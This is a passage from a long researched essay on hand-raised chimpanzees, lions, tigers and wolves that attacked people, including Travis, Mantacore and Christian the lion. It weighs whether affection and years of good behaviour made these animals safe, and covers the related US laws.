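LaFarge has since called the project unethical because it tricked Nim into thinking he was human, with no plan to protect him. In the documentary, Butler was close to tears when she said they had done him "a huge disservice" (Los Angeles Times, *Movie review*, 2011). Terrace disagrees, arguing that people eat meat, keep pets and race horses.

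The philanthropist Cleveland Amory bought Nim for Black Beauty Ranch, his animal sanctuary in Texas, where Nim lived in a cage. Sally, a former circus chimpanzee, later joined him. Hess says that when Nim broke out, he would go back for her, and the two would raid the refrigerator in the nearest house, try on shoes and sometimes get into bed and turn on the television. Chris Byrne, the manager closest to Nim, learned to welcome him calmly like an invited guest, then lead Sally back to the cage and wait for him to follow. On another visit to a house at the ranch, a small poodle barked at Nim, and he smashed it to death against a wall.

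He also attacked LaFarge when she visited him years after he had left her home. Times Higher Education's *Film review* says he beat her unconscious in revenge for the past. Another summary of the same documentary says he dragged her by the ankle after she entered his cage. LaFarge was interviewed in the film, so the attack probably happened, but its severity is uncertain and revenge is only the reviewer's interpretation. By then Nim was a grown male who had spent years in cages, and any of this could have contributed.

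Nim doesn't seem to have forgotten his first family. At the ranch he had one copy of a children's book of photographs about his life in New York. Chimpanzees tend to wreck such things, but Hess says Nim would show it to the others, then take it back and keep it safe under where he slept. He looked at the pictures of himself and his human family over and over. Part of the appeal may have been the pictures themselves, since Lucy enjoyed magazines too, but the care he took of this book suggests it meant more to him. He died of a heart attack at the ranch in March 2000, aged 26.

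## Travis and other pet chimpanzees that attacked people

Travis was a pet, unlike Lucy and Nim, who went to live with families as part of research. Sandra and Jerome Herold, who ran a towing business in Stamford, Connecticut, bought him as an infant for $50,000 in cash, according to Nieman Storyboard, a site about narrative journalism. The breeders had stunned his mother with a tranquilliser dart to get him. He had his own quarters in the Herolds' house but mostly ate and slept with the couple. He learned to brush his teeth and use a computer, and he clinked glasses with Jerome when they drank wine each night.

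Travis's case is a better test of steady affection than Nim's, because Nim kept losing his main carers. Travis lived with Sandra Herold for about thirteen years. Her only child died in a car accident in 2000 and her husband, Jerome, died of cancer in 2004, which left her alone in the house with Travis. In 2009 he maimed her friend and employee Charla Nash, whom he had known for years.

### The attack of 16 February 2009

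The local prosecutor, David Cohen, had to decide whether to charge Herold. He reviewed the police interviews, the necropsy (a post-mortem on an animal) and files from the state's Department of Environmental Protection. *Statement of David I. Cohen* describes the facts as "uncontroverted". But police could not get a statement from Nash, so the account of the minutes before the attack probably rests largely on Herold's word.

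Shortly before 3.45 p.m., Herold was on the phone to Nash when Travis let himself out of the house, and Nash offered to come and help. Before she arrived, Herold got Travis back inside, where he drank tea containing several pills of Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug. Moments later Nash pulled into the driveway, and Travis attacked her as soon as she got out of the car. Cohen doesn't explain how Travis had got outside again.

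Herold hit Travis with a shovel, stabbed him with a butcher's knife and called 911, but Travis kept attacking Nash until the police came. He then tried to get into an occupied police car through the driver's door, and an officer shot him. He went back into the house and died in his enclosure. Nash lost her hands, nose, lips, eyelids and sight. She later had a face transplant, and the Associated Press (2013) reported that she was living in a nursing home near Boston.

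### Why he attacked

Early reports suggested Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection Travis was said to have, as a cause of the attack. Illness is now the least likely of the proposed causes because the necropsy found no disease that would explain his behavior, though it couldn't show whether he felt unwell that day.

Xanax is harder to rule out. *No Charges in Chimp Attack, Civil Suit Pending* (Goldman, 2009) reports that Herold said at the time that she had given Travis the pills, but later took it back. Toxicologists found traces in his stomach and liver, so he had swallowed some. In people, Xanax can occasionally cause confusion and problem behaviour. In Scientific American's *Why would a chimpanzee attack a human?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal said the drug might have contributed, since chimpanzees react to drugs much as humans do. Cohen concluded that nobody could say whether it had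 any effect.

The timing suggests that the drug wasn't the whole cause. According to NBC Connecticut, police said that Travis had been agitated earlier in the day. He had also let himself out before he had the tea. If Nash really arrived moments after Travis drank it, the pills had little time to work.

Travis may also have felt threatened or been defending his territory. Nash drove up to his home when he was loose and probably still upset. Herold thought Travis was protecting her. Gua had done something similar when she attacked Luella Kellogg for threatening Winthrop. If Herold was right, Travis's attachment to her helped to cause the attack. But nothing in Cohen's account suggests that Nash threatened anyone, and Travis had met Nash many times without hurting her.

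Travis may not have recognised Nash. Herold pointed out that Nash had a new hairstyle, was driving a different car and was holding a stuffed toy in front of her face to get his attention. De Waal told the Stamford Advocate that the attack was "typical of the attack on a stranger", because wild chimpanzees go for the face, hands and genitals of their enemies. Nash's wounds fit that description, but we can't tell from them whom Travis thought he was attacking.

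It is also possible that Travis recognized Nash. De Waal warned in the other interview that a chimpanzee can have an underlying tension with someone it knows. Nash's brothers said that she thought Travis was mean, feared he might hurt someone and had repaired his cage more than once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chimp attack victim feared the animal might hurt someone, brothers say* (2009). Threat, mistaken identity and an old tension are all possible causes, and they could have worked together, since a person who looks unfamiliar is more alarming to an animal that is already agitated.

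Travis's treatment of Herold is also relevant to whether a bond restrains an animal. Herold beat and stabbed him during the attack, yet her injuries needed only a short hospital stay. Affection may have protected her, though it did not protect Nash. This is weak evidence, because Herold also locked herself in her car while she called for help, and Travis may have kept his attention on Nash.

### Warnings before the attack

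Cohen brought no charges. Under Connecticut law he would have had to prove recklessness, meaning that Herold knew of and consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He found no record of an earlier attack or of the state ever warning her.

Travis may have hurt people before he attacked Nash, even though there was no record of it. According to the Associated Press, Nash's lawsuit alleged that he bit a woman's hand and tried to drag her into a car in 1996, then bit a man's thumb two years later. The woman said she had reported the bite, but police had no record of it, and Herold's lawyer denied the 1998 incident. Travis was at most a year old in 1996 and two or three in 1998, so even if both bites happened, they are weak evidence of how he would behave as an adult.

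A more public warning came on 19 October 2003, when Travis got out of the Herolds' car in downtown Stamford and dodged the police for hours. Nobody was hurt, and Cohen notes that most people, including the local press, treated the escape as a nuisance. Stamford's animal-control officer took it more seriously. Dan P. Lee reports in New York magazine that she consulted primatologists and then told Herold that Travis was now a sexually mature adult with the strength of at least five men. She said that adult chimpanzees were unpredictable and could be violent, and that Herold could not keep him for the rest of his life. Herold listened but decided that Travis had never shown any capacity for violence.

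April Truitt, who ran a primate sanctuary in Kentucky, says she also pleaded with Herold to give Travis up. Herold answered, "You don't know my Travis," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Connecticut biologist raised red flag about Travis the chimp*.

Testimony in Nash's legal case suggests that Herold had begun to worry. Marcella Leone, who owned a private zoo nearby, testified that Travis got out of his cage about five months before the attack and that Herold phoned to say he needed restraining. Claims Journal's *Lawyers* reports that Herold wanted someone to shoot him with a tranquilliser gun.

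Cohen wrote that "no one made Mrs. Herold aware in any way of the risk", but that is wrong if the officer and Truitt remember their warnings correctly. Both described the warnings after the attack, so hindsight could have made them sound stronger than they were, though the two accounts agree with each other and with Leone's testimony. Cohen's narrower finding, that the state department never passed its own concerns on to Herold, may still be correct.

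ABC7 News' *Officials were warned about attack chimp* uses state records obtained by the Associated Press to describe several concerns the department had on file about Travis. A Stamford resident asked for an investigation two days after the 2003 escape. In 2004 the head of a primate rescue group wrote with recommendations for placing Travis in a sanctuary. A 2005 draft staff report recorded worries at three state agencies about Travis and three other primates.

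Elaine Hinsch, a biologist at the department, wrote the clearest warning on 28 October 2008, less than four months before the attack. Weizel (2014) names her in *Connecticut chimp attack victim seeks right to sue state*. Hinsch called the situation "an accident waiting to happen" and told her supervisors that Travis was mature, very large and tremendously strong, and that he could seriously hurt someone "if he feels threatened or if someone enters his territory".

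Hinsch also gave the department several options, according to CBS News' *Conn. Biologist Warned Of Chimp Danger*, but the department took none of them. It could have written to Herold about the law, required a stronger enclosure, offered her the choice of moving Travis elsewhere or asked the local police about zoning rules. It could have issued her a permit, which Hinsch thought would be irresponsible. It could also have had someone tranquillise Travis and take him away, but she expected this to be traumatic for everyone and full of problems.

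### Why years of good conduct were convincing

Herold had watched Travis every day since he was a baby, while the people who warned her knew chimpanzees in general. Her answer to Truitt shows how much weight she gave to that difference. Even when she worried about his future, she doesn't seem to have been thinking mainly about danger. After Jerome's death she wrote, but never posted, a letter to the owner of a chimpanzee sanctuary. In the passage that Nieman Storyboard quotes, she fears what will happen to Travis if she dies suddenly and says he needs company of his own kind, but she doesn't mention what he might do to anyone.

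Her evidence was weaker than it must have felt. If, for illustration, Travis had a one in ten chance each year of seriously attacking someone, he would still have had about a one in four chance of going thirteen years without doing so (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25). His early years should also count for less, because an infant chimpanzee can't do as much harm as an adult. At the same rate, the chance of no serious attack in the five full years between the officer's warning and the attack would have been about 59 per cent. A peaceful record like his is enough to rule out serious attacks every month, but not to show that one was unlikely ever to happen.

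Travis's record came mostly from ordinary days with familiar people. On the day of the attack, he was agitated, loose and possibly drugged, and his visitor may have looked strange to him. Hinsch's memo was a better guide to the danger than his record because she considered his size, his maturity and what might happen if he felt threatened. His behaviour at the dinner table could not show how he would react to a threat.

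Department officials made a mistake similar to Herold's. They discounted the memo because Hinsch had based it on research and not on knowledge of Travis's behaviour. They also said that the earlier calls and letters contained no specific information that Travis had threatened anyone. Waiting for a specific incident is reasonable when the first one is likely to be mild, but an adult chimpanzee may maim someone in its first attack.

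The officials held back partly because of Travis's good conduct, but also because he was popular in Stamford. The department's commissioner later wrote that they had not wanted "a battle to take custody of a local celebrity". She also blamed poor communication and a lack of expertise in exotic animals. ABC News' *Woman Mauled by Chimp Seeks to Sue State* (2012) reports that Nash's lawyer described emails in which officials discussed sending police to remove Travis and decided he was too dangerous. If the lawyer described the emails fairly, the department was treating Travis as safe enough to leave in a house even though some officials thought removing him was too dangerous.

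A muddled state law gave officials a reason to act. In 2003 Connecticut exempted people who already owned primates from needing a permit, and in 2004 it limited that exemption to animals of no more than 50 pounds (23 kilograms). Travis weighed about 200 pounds (91 kilograms), so Herold had needed a permit since May 2004. Legislative records show that he was the only primate in the state affected by the change. Another primate owner, Mary Krogh, says that officials excluded him from the exemption on purpose after she told them about him. The department denies this, and it never enforced the rule.

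### St. James Davis and Moe

St. James and LaDonna Davis, a California couple, raised a chimpanzee named Moe as their son. St. James said he had rescued Moe in Tanzania in the 1960s after poachers killed the chimp's mother. The couple taught Moe to wear clothes, shower and use the toilet, according to The Seattle Times' *Authorities try to determine how chimps got free to attack* (2005). Moe bit a police officer in 1998 and a woman the following year, ABC News' *Too Close For Comfort* reports, and animal-control officers took him away. After a long custody fight, he went to a sanctuary, Animal Haven Ranch, about 30 miles east of Bakersfield.

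St. James and LaDonna Davis drove three hours to see Moe every ten days or so. On 3 March 2005 they brought a cake for what they counted as his 39th birthday, and Moe was eating his slice in his cage. According to The Seattle Times (2005), Buddy, aged 16, and Ollie, aged 13, lived in another cage nearby and had worked for a Hollywood animal trainer until they became too strong and aggressive. The two males got out and charged. One bit off LaDonna's thumb, and when St. James pushed her out of the way, both turned on him and injured him severely. The son-in-law of the sanctuary's owners shot the two chimpanzees dead, according to the Sun Journal (2005).

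The attack shows that chimpanzees used to working with people can still be extremely dangerous to people they have no bond with. Moe was in a cage and took no part, so the attack isn't evidence for or against the strength of his bond with the people who raised him. Officials couldn't explain the attack. Deborah Fouts, who had worked with signing chimpanzees for decades, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *A Primate Party Gone Horribly Awry* that Buddy and Ollie were jealous of the attention and cake Moe was getting. Her explanation is plausible but only a guess.

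### Buck

Buck, an adult male chimpanzee, had lived with Tamara Brogoitti on her ranch near Pendleton, Oregon, for about 17 years. On the morning of 20 June 2021 he bit her 50-year-old daughter on the torso, arms and legs. The daughter hid in a basement bedroom, according to CBS News' *Oregon deputy shoots and kills pet chimpanzee that attacked woman's daughter*. Brogoitti phoned for help and told the dispatcher that Buck had to be shot, and a sheriff's deputy killed him. Two days later she told a reporter that "he was my son" (Wright, 2021, *Owner of attacking chimp credits deputy with saving her daughter's life*).

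In *Authorities Shoot and Kill 'Pet' Chimpanzee After Owner's Daughter Is Attacked*, a post for the animal-rights group PETA, Sullivan says Brogoitti had refused experts' advice. PETA campaigns against keeping apes as pets, so it has an interest in presenting the attack as avoidable. The reports don't establish why Buck attacked or how well he knew the daughter.

Travis and Buck each attacked someone close to their owner, and in neither case was the owner the most badly hurt. Lucy had also been gentler with a few people than with everyone else. Two attacks that made the news can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a chimpanzee may be dangerous to the friends and relatives of the person who raised it, even if its affection keeps that person safe. Owners would not learn of this danger from how the chimpanzee treats them.

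### The law on private ownership

Connecticut's legislature banned private ownership of large primates and other potentially dangerous animals in June 2009, after letting a similar bill die in 2004. Nash began seeking permission that year to sue the state for $150 million. In 2012 she settled with Herold's estate for $4 million, which her lawyers said covered a small fraction of her medical costs. The state's claims commissioner refused her request to sue in 2013, reasoning that no law had prohibited owning Travis when he attacked and that any duty to seize him was owed to the public in general. Her appeal to the legislature failed the following year.

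Federal law still doesn't ban keeping a primate at home, and state rules vary. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to change this with the Captive Primate Safety Act. A week after Travis's attack, the House of Representatives passed a version that would have stopped the interstate trade in pet primates, but it never became law. A version introduced in 2019 got as far as a subcommittee hearing the next year, according to ProPublica's *Captive Primate Safety Act* (2019).

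The current version, introduced in the Senate in May 2025, goes further. Its sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, was Connecticut's attorney general at the time of the attack. The U.S. Congress' *Captive Primate Safety Act* (2025) would add non-human primates to an existing law on big cats, making it illegal to breed or possess them as well as trade in them. Registered research facilities would be exempt. People who already own primates could keep them if they registered each animal within 180 days, stopped breeding, buying and selling, and allowed no direct contact with the public.

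That exemption would have let Herold keep Travis at home, but she would have had to stop letting strangers meet him. The bill would end private ownership gradually, as the existing animals died, and would do less about the danger from adult animals already living in houses.

The Captive Primate Safety Act had made little progress by late 2026. In July, LegiScan's *Captive Primate Safety Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the House version in the Natural Resources Committee, with 43 Democratic and 7 Republican sponsors. In September, Born Free USA was still using its campaign page, *Urge Your Representative to Co-sponsor the Captive Primate Safety Act!*, to seek more. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

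Few pet chimpanzees would now be affected, since most privately owned primates are monkeys and other smaller species. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *The Last Solitary 'Pet' Chimpanzee in the U.S. Deserves Sanctuary* says experts believe only one chimpanzee in the U.S. still lives alone as a pet. He is Bow, a 24-year-old whose owner, Aya Katz, raised him in her Missouri home. In October 2026 the group, which campaigns for his removal, asked three federal agencies to confiscate him under existing animal welfare and endangered species laws.

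## Lions and tigers that attacked the people who raised them

Travis and Buck each did the most harm to someone other than their owner, but in the three big-cat cases that follow, the victim was the carer. Tigers also feature in the debate about AI because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared AI to a tiger cub.

### Roy Horn and Mantacore

The illusionists Roy Horn and Siegfried Fischbacher performed in Las Vegas with white lions and tigers. In December 1996 Horn flew to Guadalajara, Mexico, to buy cubs from a zoo, and a white tiger went into labour while he was there. Her third cub stopped breathing, and Horn revived it with mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, according to Bigliardi's *Should Magicians Still be Using Animals for Magic?* The cub was Mantacore, whose name reporters spell in several ways.

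According to Contactmusic's *Roy Horn Laments Death Of Tiger That Attacked Him*, Horn cared for the tiger around the clock in what he and Siegfried called their Jungle Nursery. Reader's Digest's *Siegfried and Roy* describes Horn's method as "affection conditioning", which included sleeping beside the cubs.

By October 2003 Mantacore was almost seven and weighed about 380 pounds (172 kilograms). The Mirage, the casino hotel that hosted the show, said he had performed 2,000 times without incident. Horn had reportedly gone more than 40 years without an onstage accident involving the cats (Los Angeles Times, *Roy Horn, dark-haired half of flamboyant illusionists Siegfried & Roy, dies*, 2020). Like Travis's quiet years, these records don't rule out a real danger. A tiger with a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking at each performance would still have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 2,000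 of them peacefully.

Mantacore attacked Horn on 3 October 2003, Horn's 59th birthday, in front of about 1,500 people. Witnesses agree on much of what happened. About 45 minutes into the show, Horn brought Mantacore out for a segment in which the tiger normally stood and put his paws on Horn's shoulders. Mantacore disobeyed Horn and took hold of his arm or sleeve. Horn tapped him with the microphone and told him to stop, then tried to get away. Horn ended up on the floor, and Mantacore bit his neck and dragged him off the stage.

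Accounts differ on how Horn fell. In the Reader's Digest version, Mantacore had relaxed his grip, but Horn was still straining to pull free and toppled backwards over the tiger's leg. Chris Lawrence, the handler on stage that night, says Mantacore knocked Horn down. If Horn tripped, the fall may have set off the bite, but if Mantacore knocked him down, the attack had already begun.

One employee pulled the tiger's tail, jumped on him and grabbed his mouth, while another sprayed him with carbon dioxide. By then the bite had crushed Horn's windpipe and damaged an artery to his brain, and he survived but was partly paralysed.

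Horn maintained that Mantacore had been trying to help. He said that high blood pressure had made him dizzy and that the tiger pulled him to where paramedics could reach him. ABC7 New York's *Tiger that injured Roy of Siegfried & Roy dies* reports that the pair believed Mantacore had sensed a mini-stroke. After the tiger died in 2014, Horn said he would always believe Mantacore had acted out of "concern for my safety and well-being," according to International Business Times' *Siegfried & Roy's White Tiger, Mantecore, Who Injured Roy Horn*.

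Other people who worked with big cats rejected Horn's theory soon after the attack. Jonathan Kraft, who ran an animal refuge in Arizona, called the bite "a typical killing bite" in the Los Angeles Times' *Attack by Tiger Not Accidental, Experts Say*. Tigers do carry their cubs by the neck, so the dragging doesn't refute Horn. His theory has a harder time explaining why Mantacore had already seized his arm while he was still standing. A tiger moving a cub also doesn't crush its windpipe. Horn may have had a stroke that night, but Global News' *Siegfried & Roy animal handler alleges 15-year cover-up in tiger attack* attributes it to the blood loss.

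Lawrence gave his account publicly in 2019, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Siegfried and Roy’s handler disputes version of 2003 tiger attack* (2019). He said that when Mantacore moved off his mark, Horn should have walked him in a circle. Horn instead steered him with one arm, which brought the tiger's face into Horn's midsection and confused the tiger. Lawrence came on with raw steak and grabbed the lead, but Horn backed away and Mantacore attacked him. After letting go of Horn, the tiger walked to his cage and went "right back to his normal self".

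Lawrence also said that Horn had become less involved with the cats over the years, that many handlers thought he treated them like props, and that his "diminishing relationship" with Mantacore was a key factor in the attack. If he was right, we can learn less from the attack about what a strong, current bond can do. Lawrence saw the animals' daily care, but he was speaking more than fifteen years later. He also had his own reasons to look for a cause in Horn's conduct, because Horn had considered using a cub that night and Lawrence had talked him into using Mantacore, a decision that still haunted him. His description of what happened on stage is more useful than his account of the relationship, because an awkward turn, a tap on the nose and a retreating man could have set off even a tiger that was very fond of Horn.

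The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), which licenses animal exhibitors, closed its investigation without naming a cause. Its 233-page file included the casino's internal inquiry, a police investigation and witness statements. CBS News' *Roy Horn Tiger Mauling Case Closed* reports that investigators ruled out hunger because staff had fed Mantacore on schedule, and that a vet who examined him afterwards found him normal. They found no proof for suggestions that someone had provoked him, sprayed him with a scent or distracted him with a beehive hairdo. They concluded that he had attacked Horn, and did not endorse the idea that the tiger had been trying to rescue him.

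Lawrence says the USDA never took his testimony because the show's lawyers told staff not to talk and said they would submit a joint statement. If he is right, investigators lacked testimony from the handler closest to Horn, so their failure to find a handling error is weak evidence that there was none. They did find that the show had no barrier between the cats and the audience. The department sent the production company a warning letter, which carried no penalty.

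### West Mathewson

West Mathewson ran a safari lodge near Hoedspruit in South Africa's Limpopo province. He had hand-reared two white lionesses from cubs, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by ZimLive. He had reportedly rescued them from canned hunting, in which people shoot captive lions inside an enclosure. On the morning of 26 August 2020, he took them for their usual walk while his wife, Gill, followed in a vehicle. The lionesses attacked and killed him, and she could not drive them off.

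The early accounts don't agree on what the lionesses did. A police spokesman said both attacked Mathewson, according to DispatchLIVE's *Lions maul Limpopo lodge owner to death as wife looks on* (2020), while Agence France-Presse reported that one killed him without warning. In a BBC reporter's more detailed account, which appears in *Shock after lions maul their South African owner*, one lioness became aggressive towards the other and then turned on him. His relatives thought the attack might have been very rough play. The BBC version would explain why the attack seemed to come without warning, since the warning signs were directed at the other lioness.

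A much clearer warning had come three years earlier, in 2017, when the lionesses got out of their enclosure and killed a lodge worker who was collecting firewood. Getaway's *Owner of Hoedspruit lodge killed by lions* (2020) reports that in an interview after that death, Mathewson still described them as friendly and non-aggressive and said he walked with them for three to four hours a day.

Mathewson probably described accurately how the lionesses behaved with him. He could have reasoned that they were dangerous to strangers but that his relationship with them kept him safe. The attacks by Travis and Buck lend this some support, but Mathewson's death shows that the rule is unreliable. Three years of daily walks after the worker's death were good evidence that the lionesses did not usually want to hurt him, but this did little to protect him if the two animals fought while he stood beside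 them.

### Ryan Easley

Ryan Easley, 37, owned Growler Pines Tiger Preserve near Hugo, Oklahoma, where he performed with his tigers. On 20 September 2025, towards the end of a show, a tiger bit him around the neck and shoulder. It also shook him, according to CBS News' *Animal handler killed by tiger was performing in front of onlookers*. Sheriff Terry Park thought he had probably died instantly. When the tiger stepped away, Easley's wife ran in and moved it to another cage. Park said nobody knew why it had attacked.

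News reports often say that Easley had raised this tiger from a cub. The claim comes from Park, who spoke to ABC News two days after the death (*Oklahoma animal handler attacked and killed by tiger during performance*, 2025). Park told the Associated Press only that Easley had had it "for quite some time". A veterinary certificate shows that Easley acquired two tigers in 2012, when they were already 11 months old. PETA's *Circus World Exhibitor Acquired Tiger Cubs From Shady Roadside Zoo* (2019) reports that he also bought two cubs in July 2019. He owned at least ten tigers, and neither document identifies the one that killed him. He may well have had it since it was young, but there is no good evidence that he bottle-fed it or brought it up as Horn brought up Mantacore.

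There is also reason to doubt that he treated his tigers gently. In 2017 an undercover investigator for an animal-welfare group spent several weeks with his travelling show. Humane World for Animals' *Death of zoo owner and former circus exhibitor* says the investigator recorded him whipping a frightened tiger 31 times in less than two minutes because she would not get off a pedestal. The group campaigns against such shows, but published video from the investigation. The preserve said Easley's businesses had passed 32 surprise USDA inspections in a row, and described his connection with the animals as one of respect, daily care and love.

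People who believed in that connection described the death as an accident. Easley's father called it a "love bite". Forrest Galante, a wildlife biologist and television presenter, said in NewsNation's *Tiger ‘didn’t want to kill’ handler Ryan Easley, wildlife biologist says* that the tiger had made a mistake, like a house cat scratching its owner during play. Debbie Metzler of the animal-rights group PETA thought it had reacted to stress. None of them could know what the tiger wanted. Whoever is right, Easley's case is weak evidence about affection because of the whipping.

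### How a big cat's attack differs from a chimpanzee's

Travis attacked Charla Nash much as wild chimpanzees fight their enemies. Lions and tigers fight too, over territory, food and mates. But they are also specialised hunters of large animals, and they can use the neck bite they use on prey on a person, without any prior conflict.

Cats can hunt without being angry or even hungry, as when a well-fed house cat stalks a bird. Marvin Wasman and John Flynn showed how separate hunting and angry attacks are in experiments on domestic cats published in 1962. They passed a weak current into different parts of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. At some sites the current made the cat quietly approach a rat and bite it, while at others it made the cat hiss, raise its fur and strike with its claws. A person who stumbles, crouches or backs away may set off the quiet kind of attack in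 a big cat, which would fit what happened after Horn fell.

Play can be almost as dangerous. Cubs stalk, pounce on and bite one another, and they learn to hold back partly because a littermate bites back or stops playing. A lion's thick, loose skin protects it during rough play, but a bite that would barely hurt another lion can open a person's artery. Mathewson's relatives and Easley's father both preferred this kind of explanation, which may be right even though grieving families have an obvious reason to prefer it.

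A startled cat may also lash out before it has identified what touched it. A cat that is already aroused by something else may attack whoever is nearest, which animal behaviourists call redirected aggression. A common example is an indoor cat that sees a stray through the window, cannot reach it and bites its owner's leg. If the BBC's version is correct, the attack that killed Mathewson was probably redirected aggression.

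In all of these cases, the cat may have been attached to the person both before and after the attack. A bond affects whom an animal seeks out and relaxes with, but it may not stop a reaction that takes less than a second and starts with a fall, a fright or another lion. An attack is therefore poor evidence that the affection was false or had turned to hatred. Mantacore returned calmly to his cage, and Easley's tiger stepped back and let Easley's wife move it. Both responses fit this view, but neither proves that the animal was fond of its victim, since a cat may also be calm after killing prey.

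House cats often lash out at their owners, who treat the minor wounds and forgive them. A tiger can be just as affectionate as a house cat and no more inclined to lash out, yet be far more dangerous, because the first time it does so it may kill its carer.

### Christian the lion

The best-known evidence on the other side is the reunion of Christian the lion with the two men who raised him. John Rendall and Anthony "Ace" Bourke, young Australians living in London, bought him as a cub from the department store Harrods in 1969. He lived in the basement of a furniture shop in Chelsea and exercised in a walled churchyard. When he grew too big, they took him to Kenya, where the conservationist George Adamson prepared him for life in the wild.

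Rendall and Bourke went back to see Christian in 1971, about a year after they left him there. Adamson warned them that he might not remember them. A documentary crew filmed Christian walking slowly towards the men, then breaking into a run. He stood on his hind legs, put his front paws on their shoulders and rubbed his face against theirs. Millions of people watched the footage when it spread online in 2008.

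Christian's greeting should count as evidence of a bond, because he was free to walk away, had other lions for company, and no longer relied on Rendall and Bourke for food. Much the same was true of Lucy when she embraced Janis Carter. The greeting also shows that Christian's early attachment lasted after he had lived among other lions.

The film is much weaker evidence of restraint. It records a calm meeting with a lion that was about two years old and not yet fully grown. Nobody fell, and no rival was threatening the lion. Horn had years of equally affectionate scenes with Mantacore before the attack in October 2003. People also share the film because the meeting went well, so its fame doesn't show how often such meetings go well.

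Adamson had released Christian alongside Boy, an older lion that was used to people and had appeared in the film *Born Free*. After other animals had badly injured Boy, he fatally wounded one of Adamson's assistants, and Adamson shot the lion. This doesn't refute Christian's case, since Boy's injuries may have changed him and the assistant had not raised him. But the two lions behaved very differently, even though both were used to people and in the same man's care.

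### The Big Cat Public Safety Act

The U.S. Congress' *Big Cat Public Safety Act* (2022), which became law on 20 December 2022, bans private individuals from breeding or possessing lions, tigers, leopards, jaguars, cheetahs, cougars and their hybrids. The ban does not depend on whether the cats love their owners. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000. People who already had big cats could keep them under much the same conditions as the Captive Primate Safety Act would set for primate owners.

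The House Committee on Natural Resources estimated in its report *Big Cat Public Safety Act* (2022) that private owners held 20,000 big cats in the United States, often in poor conditions, and it cited around 300 dangerous incidents since 1990. Many of the animals had been used as cubs for tourists to hold and pose with in photographs. Cubs outgrow this at around 12 weeks, according to National Geographic, and the exhibitors then need new ones. The committee said that the grown animals went into the pet trade or to the black market for body parts.

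The committee was also concerned about police and other emergency workers who had to deal with escaped cats without the right equipment. In 2011, 56 exotic animals, including 18 tigers and 17 lions, got loose from a private property in Zanesville, Ohio. Nobody was seriously hurt, but at least 49 of the animals died during the effort to secure the area. A 2003 law had restricted interstate trade in big cats, but no federal law covered owning one, and some states had no restrictions.

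These arguments mostly concern the safety of the public and the cats, and the Act does little to protect professional trainers. It exempts exhibitors with a USDA licence if they keep the public away from the animals, and their trained staff may still touch the cats. During a public exhibition, a lion or tiger must be at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the audience unless a permanent barrier separates them. That rule would have forced Siegfried and Roy to change their staging, but it would not have kept Horn away from Mantacore.

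According to PETA's *Request to Cancel Ryan Easley’s (d.b.a. “Growler Pines Tiger Preserve”) Exhibitor’s License* (2025), Easley held such a licence when he died, nearly three years after the Act became law. After his death, Wayne Pacelle, who leads two animal-welfare groups, argued that for people who handle tigers every day, "the probabilities are just not in your favor over time". WCMU's *Who can own big cats in America?* (2026) reports that some campaigners want exhibitors to seek certification from independent bodies with stricter standards, because they think a government licence is not enough. Growler Pines announced about a month after the attack that it would close, and its animals went to other facilities.

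## Hand-raised wolves and foxes bred for tameness

The people who raised Gua, Lucy, Travis and Mantacore could change only the animals' upbringing, while breeders can also change what the next generation inherits. Dogs descend from extinct wolves that were related to today's wolves, so a hand-raised wolf shows only roughly what a dog would be like with the same upbringing but without the breeding.

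### Whether wolves become attached to people

To compare wolves and dogs, researchers use the Strange Situation Test, which the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed to study infants and their mothers. In the animal version, the wolf or dog spends seven two-minute episodes in a room with toys and two chairs. A familiar person and a stranger come and go, so the animal is sometimes with one of them, sometimes with both and once alone. An animal attached to the familiar person should greet her more warmly than the stranger, follow her when she leaves, wait for her at the door and explore more freely when she is there.

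Topál, Gácsi and colleagues (2005), in *Attachment to humans*, gave this test to hand-raised wolves, 11 hand-raised dogs and 11 ordinary pet dogs, all about 16 weeks old. The wolves came from a Budapest project that had hand-raised 13 pups, according to Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2005), in *Species-specific differences and similarities in the behavior of hand-raised dog and wolf pups*. Each wolf had its own foster parent, who raised it at home for its first two to four months. The wolves still treated their foster parents much as they treated the stranger, while the dogs clearly preferred their owners. Topál's team suggested that dogs evolved the capacity for attachment to humans during domestication.

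*Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation for human–dog attachment bonds* (Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result from a Swedish team that tested older animals. The team raised 10 wolves and 12 Alaskan huskies by hand from the age of ten days. Carers stayed with the pups around the clock for two months and then gradually withdrew. They treated both species alike and never trained or disciplined them. At 23 weeks, every animal took the test with the same stranger and the same familiar woman, the carer who had spent the most time with them.

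Both species greeted and touched the familiar woman more, and explored more when she was in the room. They also followed her more when she left, though the dogs distinguished more sharply between the two women than the wolves did. Neither species played more with one woman than with the other.

The species differed most clearly in how they coped with the situation. The wolves paced much more than the dogs and crouched only when the stranger was in the room. Some wolves also tucked their tails, which no dog did. The carers had gradually introduced all the animals to groups of up to 10 or 15 strangers through a fence, but the wolves were still afraid of this stranger.

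Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), three members of the Budapest team, disputed the conclusion in a *Comment* on the Swedish study. They pointed out that the animals already knew the test room, when the test calls for an unfamiliar one, and that the animals had shared several carers. They also thought that fear of the stranger could explain much of the wolves' preference for the woman they knew.

In *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions*, Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2023) replied that the wolves' pacing showed they were stressed even in a familiar room. They also faulted the earlier study because the Budapest wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before their test, while the dogs still lived with the people who had raised them.

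The pacing also helps answer the objection about fear. The wolves paced least in the two episodes when the familiar woman came back. The stranger left as she returned, so the wolves may have been relieved that the stranger was gone. But they also paced more when alone than after the familiar woman returned, so her presence seems to have calmed them. The critics still have a point, because the wolves paced a good deal when both women were in the room, and a carer who made them feel safe should have calmed them then too.

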